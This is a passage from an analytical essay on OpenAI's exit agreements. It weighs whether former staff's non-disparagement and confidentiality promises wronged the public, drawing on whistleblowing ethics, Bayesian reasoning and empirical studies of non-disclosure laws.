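A year later, two American watchdog groups made the public-duty view part of a broader case against OpenAI. On 18 June 2025, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project (2025) published *The OpenAI Files*, a collection of documented concerns about the company's governance, leaders and culture. They placed the exit agreements under the heading "A Culture of Recklessness and Secrecy", alongside evidence that OpenAI was neglecting safety as it raced to sell new models. They used the agreements as evidence that OpenAI was avoiding transparency, whereas many employees had treated them as a pay dispute.

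The Tech Oversight Project's press release *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) said the collection drew on over 200 sources, including testimony from dozens of former employees. Nolan's *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (2025) noted that the media had already reported much of the material. The compilers quoted Piper's description of the exit terms from Vox, so their collection is weak as independent confirmation of what the terms said and more useful as a statement of why they mattered. OpenAI did not reply to Nolan's request for comment.

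The compilers wrote that companies leading the race to AGI must meet "exceptionally high standards", and thought OpenAI could one day meet them if it made serious changes. They wanted reforms in governance, leadership vetting and how the benefits of AI are shared. They also stated that they had taken no money or direction from Elon Musk, Anthropic, Google or any other competitor. This disclosure was relevant because several of OpenAI's rivals would benefit from its embarrassment.

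The press release also contains the strongest version of the claim that OpenAI owed the public an explanation. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said that the company's nonprofit structure created a fiduciary duty to humanity, which he called "a legal obligation to every reader of this report". This goes too far as law, because in the United States a state's attorney general generally enforces a charity's duties, and a member of the public usually cannot sue. But the argument needs only the moral claim that a person can owe an explanation to people who cannot demand one in court.

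### Why hiding the agreement made matters worse

Clause 10 of OpenAI's release required people to keep its terms secret. This did separate harm, because when many people leave a company and none of them complains, most observers will conclude that little is wrong. That is a sensible inference if the leavers are free to speak.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a laboratory has cut corners on safety. Ten researchers who would know have left. If the laboratory has cut corners, each has a 20% chance of saying so in public if she is free to. If it has not, each has a 2% chance of complaining by mistake. Assume that the ten decide independently and that nobody complains.

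If the laboratory has been careful, the chance that all ten leavers stay silent is about 82% (0.98 to the tenth power). If it has cut corners, the chance is about 11% (0.8 to the tenth power). After seeing ten silent leavers, the reader should therefore lower her estimate that the laboratory has cut corners from 50% to about 12%. If all ten have signed a promise that keeps them quiet whatever happened, their silence is not evidence either way and she should stay at 50%, but she can make that adjustment only if she knows about the promise.

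| The ten leavers | What the reader knows | Her estimate that the laboratory cut corners |
|---|---|---|
| Free to speak | That they are free | 12%, which is justified |
| Bound to silence | Nothing about the promise | 12%, which is a mistake |
| Bound to silence | That they are bound | 50%, which is justified |

So a secret gag can falsely reassure the public, whereas an open one only leaves it ignorant. Former staff who kept quiet about OpenAI made the company look better than outsiders had reason to think it was, without anyone having to lie.

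The secrecy also meant that OpenAI could no longer point to former employees' silence as a sign that they were satisfied, though some of them surely were. As aysja observed, once outsiders knew that the agreements forbade any mention of the non-disparagement promise, they couldn't be confident that a given person was free of it unless that person clearly said so. The post proposed "canaries", public statements by former employees that they were under no such obligation, and a spreadsheet to record them. In the comments, a former employee whom OpenAI had released warned that others in the same position might not announce it, so a name missing from the spreadsheet would be hard to interpret.

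Immanuel Kant proposed a test for such secrecy. Roughly, an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it could not be upheld once made public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the test applies only to the principle, so it can allow some actual secrecy. For example, a laboratory can announce that it hides its security measures and go on hiding them. OpenAI's principle was that departing employees must promise not to criticise the company or lose equity they had earned, and it gave this up within a week of the first report. Companies sometimes drop a defensible policy because of bad publicity, but OpenAI's leaders didn't try to defend this one.

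The philosopher David Luban, quoted in the encyclopedia, thinks the best way to get policies that could withstand publicity is to make actual publicity more likely. This explains much of the harm in clause 10. If recruits, journalists and legislators had known about the threat to equity in 2019, OpenAI would probably have had to drop it years earlier.

### Five questions that decide how grave a breach is

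A software company that asks a dismissed salesman not to insult it in exchange for a month's pay has hardly wronged the public at all. A nuclear operator that threatens to take an engineer's pension if she mentions a cracked reactor has wronged it seriously. Five questions separate such cases:

1. What did the gag cover? A promise not to reveal a model's design keeps little from the public that it needs in order to judge the company. A promise that also covers true statements about safety is much worse, and a ban on talking to regulators is worse still. It also matters how long the promise lasts and whether people may say that they have made it.
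2. How coercive was it? A threat to savings she has already earned puts far more pressure on an employee than an offer of extra money, especially if she has a week to decide and cannot easily get advice. The public has an interest in this too, because people with something important to say are more likely to sign under that kind of pressure.
3. How far did the public depend on insiders? It depends on them very little for facts that anyone can test, such as how often a released chatbot gives wrong answers. It depends on them heavily for facts about unreleased systems, shortened tests and the reasons managers gave for hurrying.
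4. What other checks existed? An inspector with the power to demand documents, an independent auditor or a board that can remove the chief executive may discover what a silenced employee would have said. A check that exists on paper should count for less if the company's leaders have already shown that they can defeat it.
5. What did the leaders know? The public loses the same information whether they planned the gag or never read it, so their knowledge affects how much they are to blame more than how much harm they did. It also affects how far people can trust their account of everything else. Leaders who silenced critics deliberately probably expected the criticism to be damaging, while those who did so through carelessness may have had nothing particular to hide.

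## The confidentiality view: a developer may limit what insiders say

On the confidentiality view, a developer of dangerous technology may limit what its insiders say, because people outside a laboratory are sometimes safer when its staff keep quiet. For example, a former employee who published the passwords to a laboratory's servers to expose its poor security would put everyone at greater risk. Someone who holds this view can agree that OpenAI should never have threatened anyone's vested equity and still think its critics later asked for freedoms that no careful laboratory could grant.

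### What a laboratory has to protect

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without paying to train it, and can try to strip out its safeguards. Knowledge of training methods is harder to use, but it could still save a rival or a hostile government months of work. Leaks are also permanent, while a company that wrongly keeps a secret can release it later.

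Concern about an AI race adds to the case for secrecy. If the danger comes from less careful developers, a leak that helps them catch up makes it worse. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much research it would publish. But it also expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important, so the Charter gives little support to secrecy about safety itself.

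OpenAI still makes the security argument. When it published its policy on raising concerns in January 2026, OpenAI (2026) distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, and cited US national security as a reason why current and former employees must not reveal trade secrets except in a protected disclosure. Drew's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reported that AI companies had also lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. The companies have a commercial interest in this argument, and many trade secrets would not help a hostile state.

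In a letter to OpenAI that Senator Schatz's office (2024) published, US senators called vulnerable AI systems unacceptable, but they did not conclude that staff should keep quiet. They listed the company's employment practices among the things the public had to be able to trust.

### Trust between colleagues

A leak can do harm even if it helps no rival. Researchers who check models for danger need to hear about disappointing tests and unfinished launch plans, and colleagues will tell them less if they expect the information to reach the press.

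Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, made this argument in reply to the open letter of June 2024, and thezvi's *OpenAI #8* quotes his reply at length. Achiam found the spirit of the letter sensible and agreed that whistleblower protections have to exist in some form. But he objected to its request that companies not punish people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. He wrote that this "would in effect give safety staff carte blanche to make disclosures at will".

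According to Achiam, AI laboratories had long let staff voice concerns about AI in public, with their leaders' support, provided they kept confidential information to themselves. He feared that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if those researchers reserved the right to wreck a launch or attack it afterwards.

Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed with Achiam. She wrote that colleagues had asked for her views on ethical concerns before launches, even though they knew she might delay or stop one, because they did not want to launch with a serious problem and trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience suggests that a company can welcome people who object, but she was describing internal objections, while Achiam was mainly worried about publication. He is probably right that a standing right to publish would make some managers more guarded. Neither offered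 evidence beyond their own experience, so it is hard to say how much managers would withhold from safety staff.

OpenAI later used the same argument to defend its dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026, saying that its work required "a high degree of trust", according to ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026).

But Achiam's argument does little to justify the exit terms. He wrote that a narrower policy, protecting discussion of risk that reveals no confidential material, would have been "perfectly sufficient". Clause 14 of OpenAI's release threatened much of that discussion. If he was right about how freely current staff could speak, people who signed the release lost some of that freedom when they left.

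### One employee's judgement

Achiam also objected that staff would be acting on their own judgement. Suppose 100 people at a laboratory know a dangerous secret, and each independently has a 1% chance of wrongly deciding that the public ought to have it. The chance that at least one of them publishes it is about 63% (1 minus 0.99 to the hundredth power). Having staff who are sensible on average helps little, because the least cautious person can publish the secret alone.

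This is a good argument against letting each employee decide alone, but a weaker one against a process in which somebody else checks the decision. If each of the 100 must first persuade an independent body that wrongly agrees one time in ten, the chance of a harmful disclosure falls to about 10%. The signatories had asked for such a process, though they wanted staff to be free to go public until one existed.

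A commenter called Anton, whom thezvi also quoted, mocked the signatories for claiming a right to share confidential information with anyone whenever "the vibes are off". One signatory, William Saunders, described a much narrower right in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He thought a company should protect an employee who reports a concern anonymously, hears nothing within the 30 days that company policy allows, and then tells a reporter as little as she can. His bad example was an employee who ignores the process and posts a rant containing intellectual property. Saunders admitted that the letter's principles were not fully precise, so critics had some reason to complain of loose wording, but calling them "carte blanche" was an exaggeration.

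In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi took a position between the two, finding the letter's other requests reasonable but this one excessive. On this view, an employee who thinks the danger is great enough should break the rule and accept the consequences, though companies should at least not sue or blacklist her. This would deter frivolous leaks, but it would also leave the public relying on employees brave or rich enough to lose their jobs.

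Other critics complained that the signatories had revealed too little. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that they called the company reckless without offering many details. In CASMI's *The Open Letter*, a contributor was disappointed to read about non-disclosure agreements instead of the dangers of AI. But the signatories could not give many details without breaking those agreements.

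### Conditions for going public

The ethics of whistleblowing offers some support for the confidentiality view. In *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, Boot (2022) notes that people often think whistleblowing requires justification, which implies that it is wrong without a good enough reason. Delmas (2015) takes this position on unauthorised disclosures by government staff. On this view, an employee who breaks a confidence has to justify doing so.

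But only whistleblowers bear this burden. According to Oxford University Press's *Whistleblowing*, a textbook summary, a whistleblower passes on information about serious wrongdoing in her organisation to somebody she is not authorised to contact. A former employee who criticises an argument the company has published passes on no such information, so she does not have to justify herself in this way.

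The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* calls the conditions proposed by the business ethicist Richard De George the standard framework in his field. Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes them. Workers may go public about the safety of a product if:

1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
2. they have told their superiors; and
3. they have got no satisfaction and have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board.

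Insiders have a duty to go public only if they have documented evidence that would convince an impartial observer and strong evidence that publicity will prevent the harm.

By these standards, an AI researcher would rarely have a duty to speak out, because hardly anyone could show that a newspaper article would prevent a disaster that might be years away. Speaking out could more easily be permissible, but she would have to take her concern to her managers and the board first, much as OpenAI prefers. In its January policy, OpenAI (2026) strongly encouraged staff to use internal channels and listed media leaks as misconduct, but told them they were always free to report to outside authorities without notifying the company.

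De George's conditions are less useful if a company punishes people for meeting them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling superintelligent AI, said he had sent the board a memo criticising the company's security after a serious incident. He said the company formally warned him for this, and later told him the memo was the reason it was firing him instead of warning him again. OpenAI's official reason for dismissing him was that he had leaked information.

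According to an appendix to OpenAI's policy, European Union law may protect someone who goes to the press if she has already reported the concern and nobody took appropriate action in time. It may also protect her if she reasonably believes that the danger is imminent or that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation. These rules protect some public disclosures without letting every employee publish at will, which answers much of Achiam's objection.

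In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, the philosopher Michael Davis rejected theories that justify whistleblowing by the harm it prevents. He argued that they conflict with what we know about whistleblowers, who, for example, often suffer badly for speaking out and often fail to prevent harm. In his own theory, an employee should reveal her organisation's serious wrongdoing if she would otherwise be complicit in it.

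Davis's theory can require a researcher to speak even when she expects to achieve nothing, so it leaves a developer less room to insist on secrecy than De George's conditions do. But it may not apply to a researcher who has resigned, because she may already have ended her part in the wrong, although the company may go on using her work. It also requires that she be reporting a wrong, and people disagree about whether racing is one.

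### Whether a company can claim loyalty

People who join a company take on obligations to it, and supporters of the confidentiality view can argue that a former employee who attacks the company breaks those obligations. The Employment Law Group, a law firm, describes a legal duty of loyalty that requires employees to act solely for the employer's benefit in anything related to their employment. That duty could reasonably stop a current OpenAI manager from advising a rival at weekends, but it gives much less reason to restrict somebody who left five years ago and no longer acts for the company.

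The philosopher Ronald Duska went further and argued that employees owe their companies no loyalty, even while they work there. *Loyalty in business?* (2002) describes his argument that loyalty belongs only in relationships that demand self-sacrifice without expecting a reward, and that employment is not one of them. According to a chapter summary from Oxford University Press, Duska holds that a potential whistleblower has to weigh what she owes society against what she owes herself, because she may suffer reprisals.

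Duska's first premise seems too strict, since a football supporter can be loyal to her club while expecting to enjoy herself. But even if Duska is wrong, anyone who thinks employees owe loyalty would still have to explain where that duty comes from. OpenAI's staff were well paid and many believed in the company's mission, so they may have felt grateful and attached to it. Gratitude can be a reason to criticise somebody fairly and to raise a problem with them first, but it is hardly a reason to promise never to criticise them.

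Robert Larmer, another philosopher, thinks whistleblowing is entirely compatible with loyalty to an employer. This seems especially plausible at OpenAI, which had declared that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity. An employee who warned the public that the company was neglecting this duty could say she was being loyal to what she had signed up for.

A duty of secrecy does not depend on loyalty. An outside contractor who repairs a laboratory's servers for one afternoon owes the laboratory little or no loyalty, but it would still be wrong for him to sell what he saw. So if Duska is right, the confidentiality view is only slightly weakened, as long as it is limited to the claim that insiders should keep secrets.

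### Three statements by a former employee

Suppose a researcher leaves a laboratory like OpenAI and wants to say three things in an interview:

- "The company stores its model weights like this", followed by the technical details.
- "The company never gave the safety team the computing power it had promised."
- "I think the company's argument for racing is wrong."

OpenAI has a strong case for keeping secret how it stores its model weights, because the details could help a thief. Almost everyone in the dispute agrees, including Saunders, who thinks the public has no general right to know how internal systems work. An insider who believes the storage is unsafe should be able to tell the board or a regulator, who can act on the details without publishing them.

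According to Aschenbrenner, OpenAI broke its public commitment to give its superalignment team 20% of its computing power. Clause 12 of OpenAI's release defined proprietary information broadly enough to include staffing and practices, so a former employee who signed it and made a similar statement would probably have broken the non-disclosure promise as well as the promise not to disparage.

A rival could not build anything with this information. The exact number of chips might reveal the size of a planned training run, but the researcher can leave it out. Trust between colleagues is a better reason for her to keep quiet, because she may have learned about the shortage in a meeting where people spoke freely. That justifies asking her not to quote them, and to complain inside the company first. If the company ignores her, preserving that trust is a weak reason to let a false public promise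 stand. Under De George's conditions she would also have to connect the shortage to serious harm, which might be difficult. Secrecy therefore justifies some restrictions on this statement, and loyalty adds very little justification once she has left.

Neither secrecy nor loyalty justifies suppressing her opinion of the race argument. The company's leaders made that argument in public, so she can disagree with it without revealing anything confidential. While she was its spokesperson, the company could have asked her not to attack its strategy on television, but it has no such claim on her after she leaves.

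Beth Barnes, who signed OpenAI's release and later worked at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, pointed out that a non-disparagement clause adds little to a non-disclosure agreement. Non-disclosure already covers criticism based on what a person saw inside the company, so the non-disparagement clause matters only for criticism based on public information. OpenAI could have protected its secrets without the clause, which mainly added a ban on statements like the researcher's opinion of the race argument.

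### Whether criticism and secrets can be kept apart

Supporters of the confidentiality view have a better reply than an appeal to loyalty, which is that the three statements are hard to separate in an interview, even if they are easy to separate on paper. When the researcher says that the race argument is wrong, the journalist will ask why. If she has seen confidential estimates of rivals' progress, her answer may reveal them. Even if she says nothing more, a rival may guess that she knows something. If the company sued her, it would have to show which sentence came from which document. A promise not to criticise the company at all avoids these disputes, and a former employee who keeps it can be confident that she has not accidentally broken her duty of secrecy.

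Aschenbrenner's dispute with OpenAI shows how hard it can be to agree on what is confidential. He said that he had shared a document with outside researchers only after removing the confidential parts. OpenAI still called it a leak, pointing to a line about planning for AGI in 2027 or 2028. He replied that this date was already part of his team's public mission. The dispute also shows the danger of letting a company decide what is confidential, because it may treat anything embarrassing as secret.

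But OpenAI's ban was unclear. Clause 14 covered statements "reasonably calculated" to harm the company's reputation, and Barnes recalled assuming that it could not apply to reasonable, factual criticism. If someone who signed it read it so differently from its critics, it had done little to prevent arguments about what it banned.

A company could draw an equally clear line elsewhere by stating that former staff may always express opinions and discuss public information. Disputes would then arise only over facts they learned at work. In doubtful cases, the company could offer to check a draft before publication, as the CIA does with its former officers' manuscripts. Its reviewers would be tempted to cut criticism along with secrets, so someone independent should have the final say. Saunders suggested a similar role for an outside organisation that would receive confidential concerns and could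 tell the public it had serious worries without giving details.

Criticism also becomes easier to separate from secrets over time. A competitor would learn very little in 2034 from 2024 estimates of rivals' progress, and most methods from 2024 will be published or obsolete by then. A non-disclosure promise can end when the information stops being secret, but OpenAI's non-disparagement promise would have bound the researcher for life.

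### Whether the terms themselves were a secret

A company that pays one person generously to settle a complaint may understandably want to keep the agreement confidential, so that others don't ask for the same sum. That reason hardly applied to OpenAI, which gave departing employees standard papers and offered them nothing beyond the units they already had. Reading clause 10 would not have helped a rival build a better model, and a former employee who said "I promised not to criticise OpenAI" would not have betrayed a colleague's confidence.

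Jeremy Schlatter, who worked at OpenAI in 2017, described one consequence of this secrecy in a comment that thezvi reproduced. In 2024 OpenAI emailed him to release him from his non-disparagement promise. He wanted to acknowledge this publicly, but he had also promised not to reveal that the agreement existed, and the email did not mention that promise. He asked the company's human resources department for permission to say that he was free to speak, and it agreed. Schlatter admitted that he may have been unusually cautious.

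## Did the terms silence people, and what did the public lose?

Schlatter's experience shows that OpenAI's terms could keep a careful person quiet even about his own release. It is harder to establish whether they kept anyone from saying something the public needed to hear. OpenAI never cancelled vested units, but people may obey a threat that a company never carries out. The confidentiality view, however, fairly raises the possibility that most former staff would have kept quiet without any threat, because they had secrets to keep, careers to protect or nothing bad to say.

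### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, resigned in spring 2024 and refused to sign the exit papers. He explained online that he still owed the company confidentiality under something he had signed when he joined, but that he had taken on no further obligations when he left. He could therefore call OpenAI reckless but could not publish its documents as evidence.

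His vested equity was worth roughly $1.7 million and made up most of his net worth, according to a New York Times story carried by NZ Herald. He had earlier estimated that it was at least 85% of everything his family would have owned. Together, the figures imply that the family would have had about $2 million with the equity and at most $300,000 without it.

Kokotajlo refused to sign because he wanted to stay free to criticise the company, but he wrote that he was not yet sure what he would want to say and was a bit scared of media attention. He did not know whether the sacrifice had been worth it. Other departing employees were probably just as unsure, and signing would have been the easy choice, since $1.7 million is a lot to give up for the right to make criticisms they had not yet thought of.

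Kokotajlo seems to have kept his equity, since OpenAI's letter of 23 May 2024 also covered people who had not signed. The letter did not promise anyone a place in future tender offers, and it is unclear whether he has sold. When people still thought he would lose the equity, admirers discussed raising money to compensate him. One suggested funding a lawsuit instead, because a ruling against OpenAI would have helped everyone who left later.

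On 4 June, the day the open letter appeared, Platformer quoted Kokotajlo's remark to the New York Times that OpenAI's people were "recklessly racing to be the first there". The remark contradicts OpenAI's claim to be the careful developer. If he had signed the agreement and its terms had stayed secret, he would have risked his equity by saying this.

### How many people signed

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people signed or refused. aysja compiled an incomplete list of former staff and estimated that over 500 people may have signed. That figure is a rough guess at how many people OpenAI might have asked, because the list recorded who had left, and some people on it later said they had never signed.

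In the same post, aysja reported that five former employees had publicly said OpenAI had released them, and that seven had publicly said they were not subject to the terms. The two groups may overlap. Not all seven had refused to sign. Kokotajlo had refused, but aysja could not tell whether Gretchen Krueger, Cullen O'Keefe and Evan Hubinger had also refused or had never received the agreement. One former employee who commented on the post had left before any equity vested, so OpenAI had no vested equity to threaten.

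Kokotajlo was probably not the first person to refuse to sign, although some of his admirers believed he was. OpenAI's statement to Vox implied that others had left without signing.

People who did sign had different reasons. Jacob Hilton signed only to keep his equity. Beth Barnes, who signed the same kind of release, wrote in a comment on aysja's post that it had probably never occurred to her that OpenAI could take back her equity or stop her from selling it. She sold all of it in 2023 to avoid a conflict of interest with her work at METR. As far as she could recall, fear of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions.

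Barnes did think signing had influenced her somewhat, because she wanted a reputation for keeping her agreements so that AI laboratories would trust her with confidential information. If other signers felt the same, the promise restrained even people who were in no danger of losing money, and an employer could get much of the same silence without threatening anyone's equity.

Hilton, who had been under the agreement until shortly before, wrote in the same discussion that its main effect depended on how constrained each person felt. He thought some might have felt strongly constrained, while others might never have noticed the non-disparagement clause when they signed. People who didn't know about the clause could not have kept quiet because of it, so even if over 500 people signed, OpenAI probably silenced fewer than that.

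### Before and after May 2024

If the terms kept people quiet, more former staff should have criticised OpenAI after it released them from those terms, and some did. Hilton and four other former employees put their names to the open letter twelve days after OpenAI's message. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked to file a court brief against the company's restructuring. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* described a researcher who resigned over plans for advertising in ChatGPT and explained her reasons in the New York Times.

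Before the release, during the crisis of November 2023 when the board fired Altman, Geoffrey Irving posted a thread on Twitter. He had worked at OpenAI and later became research director of the UK AI Safety Institute. A former colleague thought the thread showed that Irving was willing to disparage the company in public, and Irving reported that he had never signed the agreement. This is only one case, but it is also what we would expect if the agreement was holding other people back.

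Kelsey Piper wrote in a comment on aysja's post that the overwhelming majority of people who received OpenAI's release email still made no immediate public comment. She was confident that the release had been wide because about half a dozen former employees she had spoken to beforehand all later told her that OpenAI had released them, and they had too little in common for OpenAI to have singled them out.

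This is some of the best evidence against the claim that the terms silenced large numbers of people. If hundreds of former employees had been waiting to criticise OpenAI, more of them would probably have done so that summer. Hilton suggested several reasons why people did not even mention their release. Most did not want to disparage a former employer or be associated with a controversy. Some were taking their time over what to say, and some worried about remaining legal ambiguity and other ways OpenAI might retaliate. OpenAI had caused these worries, so its exit terms could still have kept some people quiet after it dropped them.

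The rise in criticism also had other possible causes. Sutskever and Leike had just resigned, journalists were looking for more critics after Vox's reports, and the company was growing, so each year there were more former employees who might speak. The researcher who resigned over advertising was objecting to a plan that didn't exist in 2023. A simple count of critics before and after May 2024 would mix these causes up with the effect of the release.

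### Why the first charges were thin

Platformer said the signatories gave few details. It pointed out that Kokotajlo made only one specific complaint in the New York Times, about Microsoft's search engine, Bing. He said some staff thought that Microsoft had not tested a new GPT-4 model properly before adding it to Bing, which the company denied at the time.

The signatories may have said little because they had little to tell, which is what Platformer expected people who already doubted the dangers of AI to conclude. Platformer drew another possible explanation from the letter itself, that agreements still forbade the signatories to say more. Former staff still owed OpenAI the confidentiality they had promised when hired.

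Kokotajlo never signed the exit papers, so non-disparagement cannot explain why his complaint was so thin. Either he knew of little that would shock a newspaper reader, or his earlier promise of secrecy prevented him from saying what he knew. The letter's signers were also asking companies to trust them with a limited right of disclosure, which gave them good reason not to begin by leaking.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Former employees did have something to tell, because Leopold Aschenbrenner soon gave specific accounts of OpenAI's security and of the computing power it had promised to its safety team. Yet many of the signatories' worries were about how the company might behave when its systems became far more powerful, and no secret document could have confirmed those in 2024. The charges' lack of detail is therefore weak evidence that the exit terms suppressed little. It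 is better evidence that ordinary confidentiality duties, which OpenAI kept, limited the public's knowledge more than the non-disparagement promise, which it dropped.

### What happened when states weakened silence agreements

The closest general evidence comes from *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (2022), by the economists Sockin, Sojourner and Starr. It examined state laws that stopped employers from using non-disclosure agreements to hide unlawful conduct. Such laws took effect in California and New Jersey in 2019 and in Illinois in 2020. The paper included non-disparagement terms, since employers often combine them with non-disclosure agreements.

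Sockin and colleagues used millions of reviews posted between January 2015 and June 2021 on Glassdoor, a website where workers rate employers from one to five stars. They also had survey data from 33,000 workers on how common the agreements were in each industry, from 41% of workers in construction to 70% in professional, scientific and technical services.

In states that changed their laws, the researchers measured how much more ratings fell in industries where the agreements were common than in industries where they were rare. They then subtracted the same difference in states that had not changed their laws. This method, called a triple-differences design, helps separate the effect of each law from other causes, such as a bad year in the state or other workplace rules passed at the same time.

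They estimated an effect of −0.270 stars, which is the predicted change in an industry where every worker is under an agreement compared with one where none is. About 60% of workers were under one on average, so the typical effect was 0.6 × 0.270, or about 0.16 stars. The average rating was 3.48, so this was a fall of nearly 5%. The paper later appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and a summary, Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), gives similar or slightly larger effects:

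| Change in reviews after the laws | 2022 working paper | 2026 summary |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | down about 5% | down about 6% |
| Length of the section on drawbacks | up 8% | up about 8% |
| Mentions of harassment | up 22% | up 24% |
| Reviews with advice for management | up 3% | up 6% |

Reviewers did not write more about their employers' good points than before. They also became less likely to hide their job titles when they gave low ratings, which suggests they were less afraid of retaliation. Worse working conditions might explain the lower ratings, but not why reviewers became more willing to reveal their job titles.

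The economists attributed 20–30% of the effects to news coverage of these agreements, which was heaviest around the time the laws passed. Some workers may therefore have spoken up because they had read about their rights. Vox's reports may have had a similar effect on OpenAI's former staff, separate from the letter releasing them.

Other researchers found that information also reached officials and the press. Sockin and colleagues estimated that safety inspections prompted by complaints rose 43%, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change. Cheng, Li and Yang, in *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety*, found a significant increase in inspections initiated by whistleblowers. Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025), in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, found that the affected companies received more news coverage and more negative coverage.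 The increase was concentrated among companies with large workforces and high media visibility, and OpenAI was highly visible in the media.

### How far this applies to a few hundred researchers

All this is good evidence that such agreements keep some people quiet even though companies rarely sue over them, but it is less useful for estimating how many people OpenAI silenced.

OpenAI's former staff had more to lose than most Glassdoor reviewers. Glassdoor reviews are anonymous, but a researcher who wants a newspaper to take her seriously usually has to give her name. Few of the workers in the study can have had millions of dollars at stake. Sockin and colleagues expected stronger effects at small firms, where a manager can more easily guess who wrote a review. The estimated effects were stronger there, but the differences were not statistically significant.

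However, the laws protected only reports of unlawful conduct, such as harassment, and people who have been harassed have a strong personal reason to warn others. A researcher who thinks her former employer is moving too fast may feel less urgency. *Non Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* also points out that employees bound by such agreements probably still talk by word of mouth and through other private channels, so the agreements may matter less than the public record suggests.

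The results can still give a rough sense of scale. About 14% of the reviews gave one star, and the laws raised that share by about 2.3 percentage points in a typical industry. The same increase among 500 former employees would mean about twelve more harsh critics. This estimate is crude, because Glassdoor reviewers choose to write and may be unusually angry or pleased. But twelve is more than the number of former OpenAI employees who signed the open letter, and any of these additional critics might have had information the others lacked.

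### Other reasons to keep quiet

People who leave a company on good terms often have nothing bad to say about it, and many at OpenAI believed in its leadership. Platformer noted that the vast majority of staff threatened to quit in November 2023 if Altman did not return. Some were also protecting their equity, which would be worth far more under him, but it is unlikely that hundreds of people secretly wanted to criticize a chief executive they had just helped bring back.

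Barnes thought legal penalties mattered less than other pressures. She wrote that many researchers, herself included, had felt unable to share honest criticism of AI laboratories with more than a few people they trusted. She blamed confidentiality agreements, researchers' wish to be neutral experts instead of campaigners, and the informal power of the laboratories. A laboratory might, for example, become less keen to collaborate with a critic, or make life harder for the critic's friends who still worked there. OpenAI's non-disparagement terms added to these pressures, most of which remained after the company removed the terms.

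Equity can discourage criticism even without a non-disparagement clause, because holders lose money if their criticism lowers the company's value. In July 2026 a researcher named Ho, who had just left OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) that his vested equity was still locked up, made up a "huge proportion" of his net worth and was causing him stress. He still discussed the AI laboratories' business problems with a reporter. It would be harder to speak frankly about a safety failure that might prevent a stock market listing.

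### What the public lost

The public's clearest loss was time, since OpenAI tied silence to equity from 2019 and outsiders learned of it only in 2024. In between, OpenAI released ChatGPT and reached an $80 billion valuation, and its board tried to remove Altman. When the directors said that he had not been "consistently candid", former employees were among the few people who could have supported or disputed this from experience, but many of them had probably promised never to criticise the company. Nobody has shown that any of them would have spoken, or that it would have changed the outcome, but the terms made it easier for people to defend Altman that week than to accuse him.

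The terms also damaged trust in people who were supposed to judge AI companies from outside. aysja noticed that the list of former staff included several who now worked on safety evaluations or AI policy, some in senior posts at government institutes. In aysja's view, outsiders could hardly rely on an evaluator who was legally bound not to criticise one of the companies being evaluated.

Hilton thought this overstated the problem. He argued that people in such posts have good reason to avoid attacking any company, because they would look partisan, and he doubted that the agreement had constrained their official work. He may be right about how they behaved, but another commenter replied that a reasonable outsider should not simply believe an evaluator who swears that a secret promise, with her equity at stake, has never influenced her. Several of the people on aysja's list had never signed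 the agreement, so the secrecy had made people suspect them too.

People with friends inside the industry lost less. If researchers shared their doubts with a trusted few, as Barnes described, other researchers may have had a fairly good idea of what former employees thought of OpenAI. Legislators and ordinary newspaper readers did not, although OpenAI's leaders were asking them to accept the risks of the race.

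### What would settle the matter

OpenAI's own records could answer much of this. They should show who left and when, who received the release, who signed, how many units each person still held and when the company released them. A researcher could match these records with what each person said in public and make several comparisons:

- People who signed before 2019 with people who signed later. The early leavers made the promise without any equity at stake, so a difference would help separate the effect of the threat from that of the promise.
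- People who had sold all their equity with people who still held some. If fear of losing money kept people quiet, those who had sold, as Barnes had, should have been more outspoken.
- OpenAI's former staff with former staff of another AI laboratory, before and after May 2024. This would allow for the growing public interest in AI. Anthropic would be a poor choice, because it began removing its own non-disparagement terms within days.

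Even with complete records, a modest effect might not show up in so small a group. Suppose that 20 of 500 former employees, or 4%, publicly criticise the company in an ordinary year. If lifting the terms raised that number by 16%, about as much as the state laws raised the share of one-star reviews, there would be 23 critics. A count this small can easily change by four or five from year to year by chance, so nobody could tell whether lifting the terms caused the increase. A doubling to 40 would be easy to see.

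We might therefore learn more from an anonymous survey. Former employees could say whether they had ever withheld a criticism, roughly what it was about, and whether they did so because of money, a promise, secrecy or their careers. People with grievances would be more likely to reply, and some would misremember their motives. But the survey could find people who withheld criticism, whom a search of public statements would miss.

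## Are insiders the best judges of the race reasoning?

The public-duty view depends on insiders having known things that the public needed and could not learn elsewhere. If outsiders could judge the case for racing just as well, OpenAI still treated its staff badly, but the public lost much less.

Race reasoning of the kind OpenAI's leaders have used combines four claims:

- Rivals are close to building powerful AI.
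- Rivals are less careful.
- This developer is careful enough.
- Slowing down would not help.

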